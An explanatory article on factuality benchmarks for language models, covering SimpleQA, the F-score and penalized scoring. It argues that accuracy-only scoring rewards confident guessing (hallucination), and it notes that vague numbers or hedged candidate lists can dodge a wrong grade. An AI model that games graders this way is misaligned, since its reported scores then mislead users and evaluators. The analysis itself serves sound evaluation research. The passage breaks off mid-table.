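# Factuality metrics that separate wrong answers from abstentions

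## Correct, wrong or declined: how a score combines three outcomes

A factuality metric measures how reliably a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers questions of fact. Researchers compute it from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that they put to every model under comparison. The usual metric is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. When a model lacks a fact, it can decline to answer, or it can confidently give a plausible but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. Accuracy gives zero for either response, but other metrics count the two separately, and some subtract points for false answers.

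### The three outcomes and the scores built on them

Most of these metrics use closed-book questions, which the model must answer from memory, without a search engine or documents. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a well-known set of these questions from OpenAI. One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (the answer is Michio Sugeno). Each question has a single answer that does not change over time, so a second language model, the grader, can compare the response with a reference answer and assign one of three labels.

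Another SimpleQA question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response is correct if it gives this name and doesn't contradict it. A response that says Virgil van Dijk scored is wrong, even if it also names Weghorst and hedges about van Dijk. Answering "I don't know" or suggesting an online search instead is an abstention, which benchmarks often label "not attempted".

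Suppose a benchmark has n questions, and a model answers c correctly, answers i incorrectly and abstains on a, so that c + i + a = n. These counts give three scores.

- Accuracy is c/n. Errors and abstentions both earn zero.
- Correct given attempted is c/(c + i). Abstentions drop out of the calculation.
- The penalized score is (c − L·i)/n. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs L points. With L = 1 this is the net score, the share correct minus the share incorrect.

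In an invented example, two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A attempts nearly all of them, while Model B declines half.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 36 |
| Errors | 50 | 14 |
| Abstentions | 5 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 45% | 36% |
| Correct given attempted | 47.4% | 72.0% |
| Penalized score, L = 1 | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| Penalized score, L = 3 | −1.05 | −0.06 |

Model A leads on accuracy by nine points and trails on everything else. Neither model has changed between the rows; only the arithmetic has.

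Accuracy and correct given attempted are more useful together than alone, because readers can recover all three counts from the pair. Dividing accuracy by correct given attempted gives the share of questions attempted, which Chen and Li (2026) call coverage in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*. For Model B, that is 36% divided by 72%, or 50%. If a developer publishes only one of the two numbers, readers can't work out how often the model was wrong.

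Correct given attempted is flawed as a ranking on its own, because a model that answers only one question out of 100, and gets it right, scores 100%. More generally, answering one more question raises the expected ratio only if the chance of being right exceeds the model's current ratio. Model B, at 72%, would on average lower its ratio by giving an answer with a 70% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues therefore combine the ratio with accuracy in a single F-score.

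### Why a guess never loses under accuracy

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If a model's answer to a question has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, compared with 0 for abstaining. Since p cannot be negative, answering never has the lower expected score, however unsure the model is. The same is true of the actual score, because a wrong answer earns no less than an abstention and a right answer earns more.

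Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a slightly stronger result, that abstaining is strictly worse than the best available guess. They assume a finite list of plausible responses, at least one of which is correct. The responses' probabilities of being correct must then add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a probability above zero. Its expected score is therefore positive, while abstaining always scores zero. The proof does not assume that the model's beliefs are well founded, and it applies equally to a model that can use a search engine, since on some questions the search will turn up nothing decisive.

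Guessing can raise a model's accuracy even when each guess is very unlikely to be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and "I don't know" has none. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guessed would get about 2.7 right and 997 wrong, and would have higher accuracy than a model that declined every time. An earlier version of the research, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compares two models with identical knowledge. The one that always guesses scores higher on accuracy than the one that signals uncertainty whenever it is unsure.

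### The break-even confidence

A penalty changes this calculation. The answer now earns 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L.

An abstention is still worth 0. Answering is therefore the better choice when (1 + L)p is greater than L, that is, when

p > L/(1 + L).

The quantity on the right is the break-even confidence, t. Solving for L shows that a benchmark designer who wants models to answer only above some confidence t should set the penalty for an error to L = t/(1 − t). The table gives the four pairs of t and L that Kalai and colleagues use in their 2026 experiments, with the expected value of two sample answers, one 60% likely to be right and the other 80%.

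| Error penalty L | Break-even confidence t | Value of a 60% answer | Value of an 80% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

The first row is plain accuracy, under which any answer with a chance of being right is worth giving. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but the formula gives 3, and the 2026 paper has the corrected figure.) Human exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have used penalties of this kind.

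The same threshold applies to a model's results as a whole. The penalized score is positive when c is greater than L·i, which is the same as correct given attempted being greater than L/(1 + L). Wei and colleagues note that with a penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if at least 90% of its attempted answers are right. In the invented example, Model B gets 72% of its attempted answers right, which is above the 50% threshold for L = 1 but just below the 75% threshold for L = 3, so its score at L = 3 is −0.06. A program that answered "I don't know" to all 100 questions would score 0 and beat both models at L = 3. A negative score means that the model would have scored higher at that penalty by declining every question.

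The derivation assumes that the model can estimate p accurately and acts on the estimate. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a trained model may do neither. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its internal estimate is 90%. At any penalty between 1.5 and 9, the break-even confidence lies between 60% and 90%, so the model will answer such questions when it should abstain. The derivation also assumes that the model knows the penalty, L. On most benchmarks it does not, so OpenAI's researchers have proposed writing the penalty into the question.

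### Charging for errors or paying for abstentions

A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, partial credit t for an abstention, and 0 for an error. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p for answering and t for abstaining, so it should answer when p is greater than t. Many people find this version easier to understand. If an abstention earns 75% credit, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

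The two schemes are the same score on different scales. Take the credit score s for a single response, subtract t and divide by 1 − t:

- a correct answer becomes (1 − t)/(1 − t) = 1;
- an abstention becomes (t − t)/(1 − t) = 0;
- an error becomes (0 − t)/(1 − t) = −t/(1 − t) = −L.

These are the marks of the penalty scheme. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the scores, so the two schemes always rank models the same way. With t = 0.5, Model A gets 45 points for its correct answers and 2.5 for its five abstentions, an average of 0.475. Model B averages 0.61. Rescaling these averages gives −0.05 and 0.22, the net scores in the earlier table.

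The two scores do differ in scale. The credit score always lies between 0 and 1, and a model that abstains on every question receives t, so at t = 0.9 it scores 90% without answering anything. The penalized score gives the same model zero. Readers comparing results from two benchmarks need to know which scale each one uses.

Some schemes both give credit for abstentions and penalize errors. Chen and Li show that combining a credit ρ for abstaining with a penalty λ for errors is equivalent to using a single penalty of (λ + ρ)/(1 − ρ). If a benchmark deducted 1 point for an error and gave a quarter point for an abstention, the equivalent penalty would be 1.25/0.75, or about 1.67, and the break-even confidence would be 62.5%.

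### An older problem: when a machine should refuse to classify

The reasoning is decades older than language models. In 1970 C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, published "On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff", about machines that sort patterns into classes, such as optical readers that identify printed characters. Such a machine could name a character, rightly or wrongly, or it could reject the pattern and pass it on for a second scan or for a person to inspect.

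Chow's rule, which the 1970 paper takes over from earlier work, is to reject a pattern whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. That threshold depends on what a correct recognition, a rejection and an error each cost. Setting the three costs at −1, 0 and L, so that a correct answer counts as a gain of one, gives a threshold of L/(1 + L), the break-even confidence again. (Chow's own symbol t stands for the complement, 1 minus this threshold.)

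The 1970 paper also describes the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Some rejected patterns would have been recognized correctly, so the error rate seldom falls by as much as the rejection rate rises. Under the optimal rule, the tradeoff at the margin depends only on the threshold. If the machine rejects every pattern it has less than a 50% chance of recognizing correctly, the patterns just below the threshold are as likely to be right as wrong, and rejecting them loses one correct recognition for each error avoided. At a threshold of 90%, it loses nine. Each further reduction in errors therefore sacrifices more correct recognitions, a pattern Chow observed that engineers also met in practice. This implies that a language model that reaches a very low error rate through abstention alone has probably declined many questions it could have answered.

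### The penalty at which two models tie

Since the ranking of two models can depend on L, it helps to know where it turns over. Models A and B have equal penalized scores when

c_A − L·i_A = c_B − L·i_B.

Collecting the terms in L gives the tie point:

L* = (c_A − c_B)/(i_A − i_B).

For the invented models this is (45 − 36)/(50 − 14) = 9/36 = 0.25. Choosing A over B brings nine more correct answers and 36 more errors, or four more errors for each additional correct answer. A has the higher accuracy, but it is the better choice only if an error counts for less than a quarter as much as a correct answer. B is better if an error counts for more than that. The tie corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.25/1.25 = 20%, which is low.

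The formula yields a positive number only when one model has both more correct answers and more errors than the other. If a model has more correct answers and the same number of errors or fewer, it scores higher at every penalty. The calculation requires only the published counts, not a choice of L, so a reader can do it for any two models whose developers report errors and abstentions separately.

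### Scores as targets

The choice of score matters because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, developers effectively optimize scores throughout development, when they select data, architectures and algorithms. Some researchers also use the penalized score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward responses with higher reward. One such method, TruthRL, cited by He and colleagues, sets the penalty at 1.

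A penalty that works well for ranking finished models can work poorly in training. Chen and Li studied models solving mathematics problems under a hard limit on output length, where a model can avoid a wrong answer by running out of room. With a penalty of 1, training favours giving no answer on any problem where fewer than half of the submitted answers are right. A weak model may then stop attempting hard problems before it has learned to solve them. In their simplified mathematical model, a solver that succeeds on 20% of its attempts recovers only if it starts by attempting more than 36% of the time, while one that starts at 25% drifts toward never answering.

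Chen and Li's experiments support this. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty answered 29.4% correctly and 10.2% incorrectly. A second copy, trained on correctness alone and then given a separate filter to withhold doubtful answers, answered 33.9% correctly and 7.1% incorrectly. Solving mathematics problems under a length limit is different from recalling facts, so these figures may not apply to closed-book questions. The break-even formula does apply, so a high penalty makes abstaining the best-scoring response to most questions for a model that knows little.

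## SimpleQA and the F-score

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, on October 30, 2024. Older question sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy to show differences between the best models, and Wei and colleagues wanted a replacement that was hard for models and easy to grade. They also wanted to know whether models "know what they know", so they designed the grading to count abstentions separately from errors.

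### Questions chosen to defeat GPT-4

According to *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write short questions with answers. Each question had to have a single answer. A trainer could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. The question also had to be answerable by the end of 2023.

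The questions are difficult because they were filtered against OpenAI's own models. Before submitting a question, the trainer looked at four model responses and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. For most of the project, all four responses came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of these models with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier and more useful for evaluating smaller models.

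Because of this filter, a SimpleQA score is a poor guide to how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. The questions were selected for GPT-4's mistakes, so a model that scores 40% would probably do much better on the questions people usual​ly ask. The filter may also have tilted the set towards subjects on which GPT-4 guesses, since declining to answer did not count as a failure. To check that the questions weren't hard only for OpenAI's models, Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models, which were not used in the selection. These also scored poorly.

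A second trainer then answered every question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites. As a final check, a third trainer answered a random 1,000 questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that 15 were acceptable answers the grader had misjudged, 13 were the trainer's mistakes, and 28 were caused by a fault in the question or its reference answer. For example, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the same exhibition in two different years. OpenAI therefore estimates the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

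Faults on that scale have little effect on accuracy, but a penalty for wrong answers magnifies their effect on the score. Suppose a model answers every question correctly, but the reference answer is wrong on 3% of them. Its measured accuracy is 97%. With an error penalty of 9, its score is 0.97 − 0.27, or 0.70.

### How the grader labels a response

The grader is a ChatGPT model with a long prompt of rules and examples. Many of the examples concern the names of Barack Obama's children, with the reference answer "Malia and Sasha."

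| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it | "sasha and malia obama" |
| Incorrect | Something in the response contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" |
| Not attempted | The response lacks the full answer but contradicts nothing | "I don't know" |

Doubt alone does not change the label. When the question asks for the names of Obama's children, a response that gives both names and adds that the model would have to double-check is correct, while a tentative suggestion of a wrong name is an error. A response that gives only "Malia" is an error, but one that names Malia and admits to being unsure about the other child is an abstention. If a model says it doesn't know the names but adds that Obama has three children, the grader marks an error, because he has two.

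Vague numbers also count as abstentions. If the reference answer is 120,000, a response of 113,000 is graded wrong, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" are graded "not attempted" because they neither confirm nor contradict the reference. A model can therefore avoid a wrong grade by giving a vague number as well as by declining to answer.

Wei and colleagues did no formal study of the grader. They read 300 graded responses, 100 with each label, and disagreed with two.

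### The first results

OpenAI tested eight models, some its own and some Anthropic's. All are now old, but the results show how differently models treated questions they could not answer. The table shows six of the eight. Its figures are percentages except in the last column, which adds the net score calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Correct | Errors | Abstentions | Correct given attempted | F-score | Net score |
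|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 47.0 | 44.8 | −0.054 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 38.4 | −0.226 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 44.5 | 35.0 | −0.072 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 11.3 | 9.4 | −0.553 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 8.6 | −0.819 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 20.6 | 8.2 | −0.145 |

(The paper has 38.0 for GPT-4o's correct given attempted, but its counts give 38.6.)

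Claude 3 Haiku abstained most often, on 75.3% of questions, followed by Claude 3 Sonnet at 75.0%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly ever abstained. The two o1 models, which OpenAI trained to spend longer reasoning before they answer, abstained more often than the GPT-4o models. OpenAI suggested that they may use the extra reasoning to detect when they lack an answer, but it did not test this.

GPT-4o ranks second of the eight models on accuracy and F-score but sixth on net score, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only a seventh as many questions correctly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tie if each wrong answer loses about 0.38 points and each correct answer earns one point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher if the penalty is larger, such as half a point. Every model has a negative net score because each got more than half of its attempted answers wrong.

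When Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, the percentages were consistently too high. They also asked a model the same question 100 times and counted how often its most frequent answer came up. Answers that came up more often were more likely to be right, and for o1-preview the frequency roughly matched the accuracy. Repeated sampling can therefore indicate how reliable an answer is even when the model's stated confidence is too high.

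### The F-score and its break-even point

The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and correct given attempted: 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which stays close to the smaller of the two values. With n questions in total, c correct answers and i errors, the reciprocals are n/c and (c + i)/c, so

F = 2 / (n/c + (c + i)/c) = 2c/(n + c + i).

(The paper's appendix uses n for only the unanswered questions, so the same formula appears there as 2c/(2c + 2i + n).) For the invented models from the previous section, Model A's F-score is 90/195, or 46.2%, and Model B's is 72/150, or 48.0%. Model B, which is nine points behind on accuracy, is ahead by under two points on F-score. If a model attempts every question, c + i equals n and the F-score equals accuracy.

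Now suppose the model answers one more question that it would otherwise have declined, with probability p of being right. The denominator n + c + i goes up by 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The numerator goes up by 2 if it is right and stays the same if it is wrong, so on average it rises by 2p. Writing D for the old denominator, the attempt raises the expected F-score when

(2c + 2p)/(D + 1) > 2c/D.

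Multiplying out and cancelling leaves 2pD > 2c, which is p > c/D. Since F is 2c/D, the condition is

p > F/2.

The break-even confidence under the F-score is half the model's own F-score. It reaches its maximum of 50% only for a model that answers every question correctly. It was 22.4% for o1-preview, 19.2% for GPT-4o, and 4.1% for Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3 Haiku would have raised its F-score by answering any question it had a 5% chance of getting right.

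The F-score can reward guessing even when most of the guesses are wrong. For example, suppose a model is 90% likely to be right on 20 questions out of 100 and 20% likely on the other 80. If it answers only the first 20, it can expect 18 correct answers and 2 errors, for an F-score of 30%. If it answers all 100, it can expect 34 correct answers and 66 errors. Its F-score rises to 34%, while its net score falls from 0.16 to −0.32.

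Wei and colleagues acknowledge the problem but understate it. They write that the F-score rewards guessing whenever a model is at least 50% sure, and they prove in the appendix that an answer with a 50% chance of being right always raises the expected score. The proof is correct, but it shows only that a 50% chance is enough, and the calculation above shows that a much lower chance usually is too. The main text also states the warning only for models that score below 50%, a condition that the appendix does not need.

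The F-score can also be translated into an error penalty. Putting t = F/2 into the formula L = t/(1 − t) gives

L = F/(2 − F).

Two models with the same F-score have equal penalized scores at this value of L. At an F-score of 30%, the implied penalty is 0.18. At 9%, it is just under 0.05, so an error subtracts about a twentieth of what a correct answer adds. This small penalty explains why o1-mini's F-score in OpenAI's table was less than one point higher than GPT-4o-mini's, even though o1-mini made 27 fewer errors per hundred questions and got almost the same number right. The implied penalty rises as models improve, but it never exceeds 1.

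The paper gives an example of how the F-score trades correct answers against errors. A model that answers everything and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets 19% of all questions right, and is right on 80% of those it attempts, has about the same score. Per hundred questions, the second model gives 11 fewer correct answers and about 65 fewer wrong ones. A hospital or a law firm would prefer the second model, while someone playing a pub quiz might prefer the first.

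Wei and colleagues propose the penalized score as an alternative without this loophole, since its break-even confidence is the same for every model. They consider it a drawback that someone has to pick a "somewhat arbitrary" penalty to suit a particular use. They reported F-scores but no penalized scores, and later users of the benchmark did the same. They thank Adam Kalai for pointing out the F-score's limitation. Kalai later led the research on accuracy and guessing described in the previous section.

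### Google's cleaned-up version

By 2025 SimpleQA had become a standard test, but researchers at Google thought its questions were too repetitive and too often wrong to track progress. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 questions on the founding of Colombian municipalities, and nearly a third of all the answers were dates. In September 2025 they released a reduced set of 1,000 questions. The table shows the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at each stage of the reduction.

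| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro F-score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Sources that restrict AI crawlers removed | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Topics and answer types rebalanced | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Conflicting sources resolved | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Acceptable ranges added for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
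| Easiest questions dropped | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Correcting the reference answers made the benchmark easier, since models no longer lost points for contradicting wrong ones. Adding acceptable ranges for numerical answers raised the score by almost two points with no change to the model or the set of questions. Haas and colleagues then discarded questions that all the leading models got right, to leave room for improvement, and the score fell back to about where it had started.

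They had also favoured hard questions at earlier stages. When several questions shared a source, they kept one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, if there was one. GPT-4o, one of the models used in this selection, scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, perhaps because they share gaps in knowledge with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

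The researchers also made three changes to the grader's prompt. To find the prompt's weaknesses, they had the original grader label each response ten times, with its randomness increased, and read the responses on which its labels disagreed most.

- A numerical answer is now correct if it falls within a range written into the reference. For the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019, the reference is 8,282 and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 will do, so 8,333 went from wrong to right.
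- The grader looks only at the part of the response that directly answers the question, and ignores additional information.
- A response that lists several candidates must settle on one. If it doesn't, the grader labels it not attempted.

OpenAI's and Google's prompts differ on responses that list several candidate answers. OpenAI's prompt treats a response that offers three possible pairs of names for Obama's children, one of them right, as an error, while Google's treats practically the same response as an abstention. Counting such responses as abstentions instead of errors leaves accuracy unchanged but raises correct given attempted and the F-score. Researchers still dispute how to label such hedged answers, and F-scores from the two prompts are not strictly comparable.

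Gemini 2.5 Pro came first at launch with an F-score of 55.6%. The next table shows seven of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested without web search, because models that can search score almost perfectly. Errors are the share attempted minus the share correct.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Errors (%) | Abstentions (%) | F-score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 |
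| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 24.6 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 23.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first by answering more questions correctly, rather than by abstaining. It attempted nearly every question, so its F-score and accuracy are almost the same. Lower in the ranking, the order depends on the metric. GPT-5 is ahead of o3 on the F-score and behind it on accuracy, although both gaps are smaller than the sampling error of about 1.6 points on 1,000 questions. GPT-5 Mini and o4-mini also switch places, with an accuracy gap of nearly six points.

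The most telling comparison is between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose F-scores differ by a tenth of a point even though Gemini 2.5 Flash made more than four times as many errors. Claude Opus 4 ranks ninth of the 13 models on accuracy, seventh on the F-score and fourth on the net score. It is one of only four models with a net score above zero.

### Scores in 2026

Scores on SimpleQA Verified have risen a good deal since its launch, at least for Google's models. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, a December 2025 announcement, reports 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It calls both figures accuracy, although Google researchers had made the F-score the benchmark's main metric three months earlier.

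*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a wider comparison from mid-2026. It lists 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 46.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.3% for GPT-5.4. The metric is Pass@1, the share of questions a model gets right in a single try, which is the same as accuracy. The comparison does not include abstention rates or models released later in 2026.

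Accuracy alone sets limits on the F-score. For a model with accuracy A, the F-score ranges from A, if the model never abstains, to 2A/(1 + A), if it abstains on every question it doesn't answer correctly. This gives the following ranges for the four models.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Lowest possible F-score (%) | Highest possible F-score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6 | 75.6 | 86.1 |
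| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.9 | 57.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.2 | 46.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 62.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest F-score whether the other models answered incorrectly or abstained on the questions they missed. The figures do not determine the order of the other three models, or whether Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers to half of the questions or to hardly any. Claude Opus 4.6 could be well behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or ahead of it if Claude Opus 4.6 declined most of the questions it did not know and DeepSeek-V4-Pro guessed.

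Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks on many models, likewise publishes only the share of correct answers. On its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI says that this departs from Google's method and that it prefers the simpler measure because it is easier to interpret. The grader still returns three labels, but since August 2026 Epoch AI has also instructed models to guess, which leaves very few abstentions.

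Wei and colleagues describe the ideal model for SimpleQA as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and does not attempt those on which it lacks confidence. In its announcement, OpenAI likewise calls for few incorrect answers as well as many correct ones. When a report gives only the share of correct answers, a model gets no credit for declining questions it is unsure about.

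## OpenAI's study of two small models and of stated penalties

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small model released in 2025, gets fewer SimpleQA questions right than the older o4-mini but also gives far fewer wrong answers. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues used the two models to show how scoring by accuracy favours guessing, and proposed stating the penalty for an error in each benchmark question. For their April 2026 paper in *Nature*, they retested both models and measured how four larger ones responded to stated penalties.

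### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues gave both models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with no instruction about guessing. The first three rows of the table are their results, and the other three are derived from them.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Errors | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstentions | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct given attempted | 43.5% | 21.1% |
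| F-score | 23.4% | 20.9% |
| Net score | −0.048 | −0.562 |

Per hundred questions, o4-mini gave about 61 more answers than GPT-5-mini. These brought it 4.6 more correct answers and 56 more errors, which is enough to win on accuracy. The two models tie at a penalty of

L* = (20.6 − 16.0)/(76.8 − 20.8) = 4.6/56.0 ≈ 0.08.

GPT-5-mini scores higher at any larger penalty. A user would prefer o4-mini only if they thought a wrong answer does less than a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good.

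The F-score also ranks GPT-5-mini first, but by only two and a half points. At scores this low, the F-score effectively deducts about an eighth of a point per error, so 56 fewer errors make little difference. On the net score, the models differ by more than half a point per question.

The figures in the September 2025 post, which Kalai and colleagues took from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, are slightly different. GPT-5-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%, against 24%, 75% and 1% for o4-mini. The tie point on those figures is 2/49, or about 0.04. For the later run, the researchers used OpenRouter, a service that provides access to models from many developers, with its default settings. That may be why GPT-5-mini declined more often in that run.

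Neither set of results shows whether o4-mini has learned more facts than GPT-5-mini or only guesses more often. A second run by Kalai and colleagues helps distinguish the two, because they told both models never to abstain.

| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Errors | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Abstentions | 1.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini now gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than o4-mini, so it scores higher at every penalty, including zero. The accuracy gap is small but statistically significant. o4-mini's results hardly changed because it was already guessing.

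The second run also shows how well GPT-5-mini chose when to abstain. When it had to guess, it gave 5.8 more correct answers and 55.9 more wrong ones per hundred questions. If its other answers stayed much the same, fewer than one in ten of the added answers were right, compared with 43.5% of those it gave when it could abstain. Abstaining lowered its accuracy by almost six points but raised its penalized score at any penalty above about 0.10.

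### Confidence targets and open rubrics

In the September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues suggested adding a confidence target to each question. With a target of 75%, the model would be told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. Telling a model to guess is the case where mistakes carry no penalty. Exam instructions often include the same kind of rule when there is negative marking, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile. Most earlier researchers who penalized models for errors did so without telling the model.

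One reason to state the penalty is that nobody can say what the right penalty is. Ideally it would match the harm an error does, but that varies with the question and the user. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, is usually less serious than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. Developers are unlikely to agree on a hidden penalty, just as students would complain about an exam with an undisclosed deduction. If the question states the penalty, even a randomly chosen one gives an objective test, since every model is given the same rule.

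A hidden penalty also forces a compromise. A model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it if the penalty is 1 and abstain if the penalty is 3. If it doesn't know which penalty applies, it has to respond the same way in both cases, which will be the wrong choice in one of them. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a single model could be best at every penalty if the penalties are stated, but that only a perfect model can be if they are hidden.

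They call the ideal response to these targets behavioral calibration. At each target, a behaviorally calibrated model answers the questions it has a higher chance than the target of getting right, and declines the rest. It doesn't need to state its confidence as a percentage, which an ordinary test of calibration would require. Researchers can check for behavioral calibration by repeating a benchmark at several targets and comparing the shares of correct and wrong answers.

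In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues recommended adding confidence targets to benchmarks on which developers already compete, such as SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing software bugs. They doubted that additional specialist hallucination tests would help, because nine of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed gave no credit for abstaining.

The *Nature* paper renames the two kinds of test. The model can see how errors and abstentions will be scored in an open rubric, but not in a closed one. In the experiments, Kalai and colleagues described the scoring rule as partial credit for abstaining. A small trial with deductions instead gave similar results.

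### A consistency check on four larger models

The main experiment is about incentives. Researchers know several ways to make models hallucinate less, and Kalai and colleagues wanted to see whether a developer guided by benchmark scores would adopt one. They chose a simple method:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
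3. If they are, the first answer stands. If not, the model abstains.

A model tends to give the same answer each time when it knows a fact well, and is more likely to change its answer when it is guessing. Similarly, Wei and colleagues had found that when they asked the same question 100 times, the more often an answer came up, the more likely it was to be right.

Kalai and colleagues tried the check in February 2026 on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used all of SimpleQA, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The table shows the average score per question, which is accuracy when L = 0 and the net score when L = 1.

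| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
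| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The check lowers closed-rubric accuracy for all four models and raises every other score. All of these differences are statistically significant.

Accuracy falls under the closed rubric because the check can only turn answers into abstentions, and some of the answers it withholds are right. A developer looking only at accuracy would conclude that the method makes every model worse.

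The closed-rubric columns also show how many errors the check prevents. Both columns contain scores for the same responses, so the difference between them is the share of errors. The next table uses this difference to compare the check's benefits and drawbacks in percentage points. The figures are approximate because the published scores have only two decimals.

| Model | Errors without check | Errors with check | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost | Penalty at which the check breaks even |
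|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 | 9 | 19 | 10 | 0.5 |
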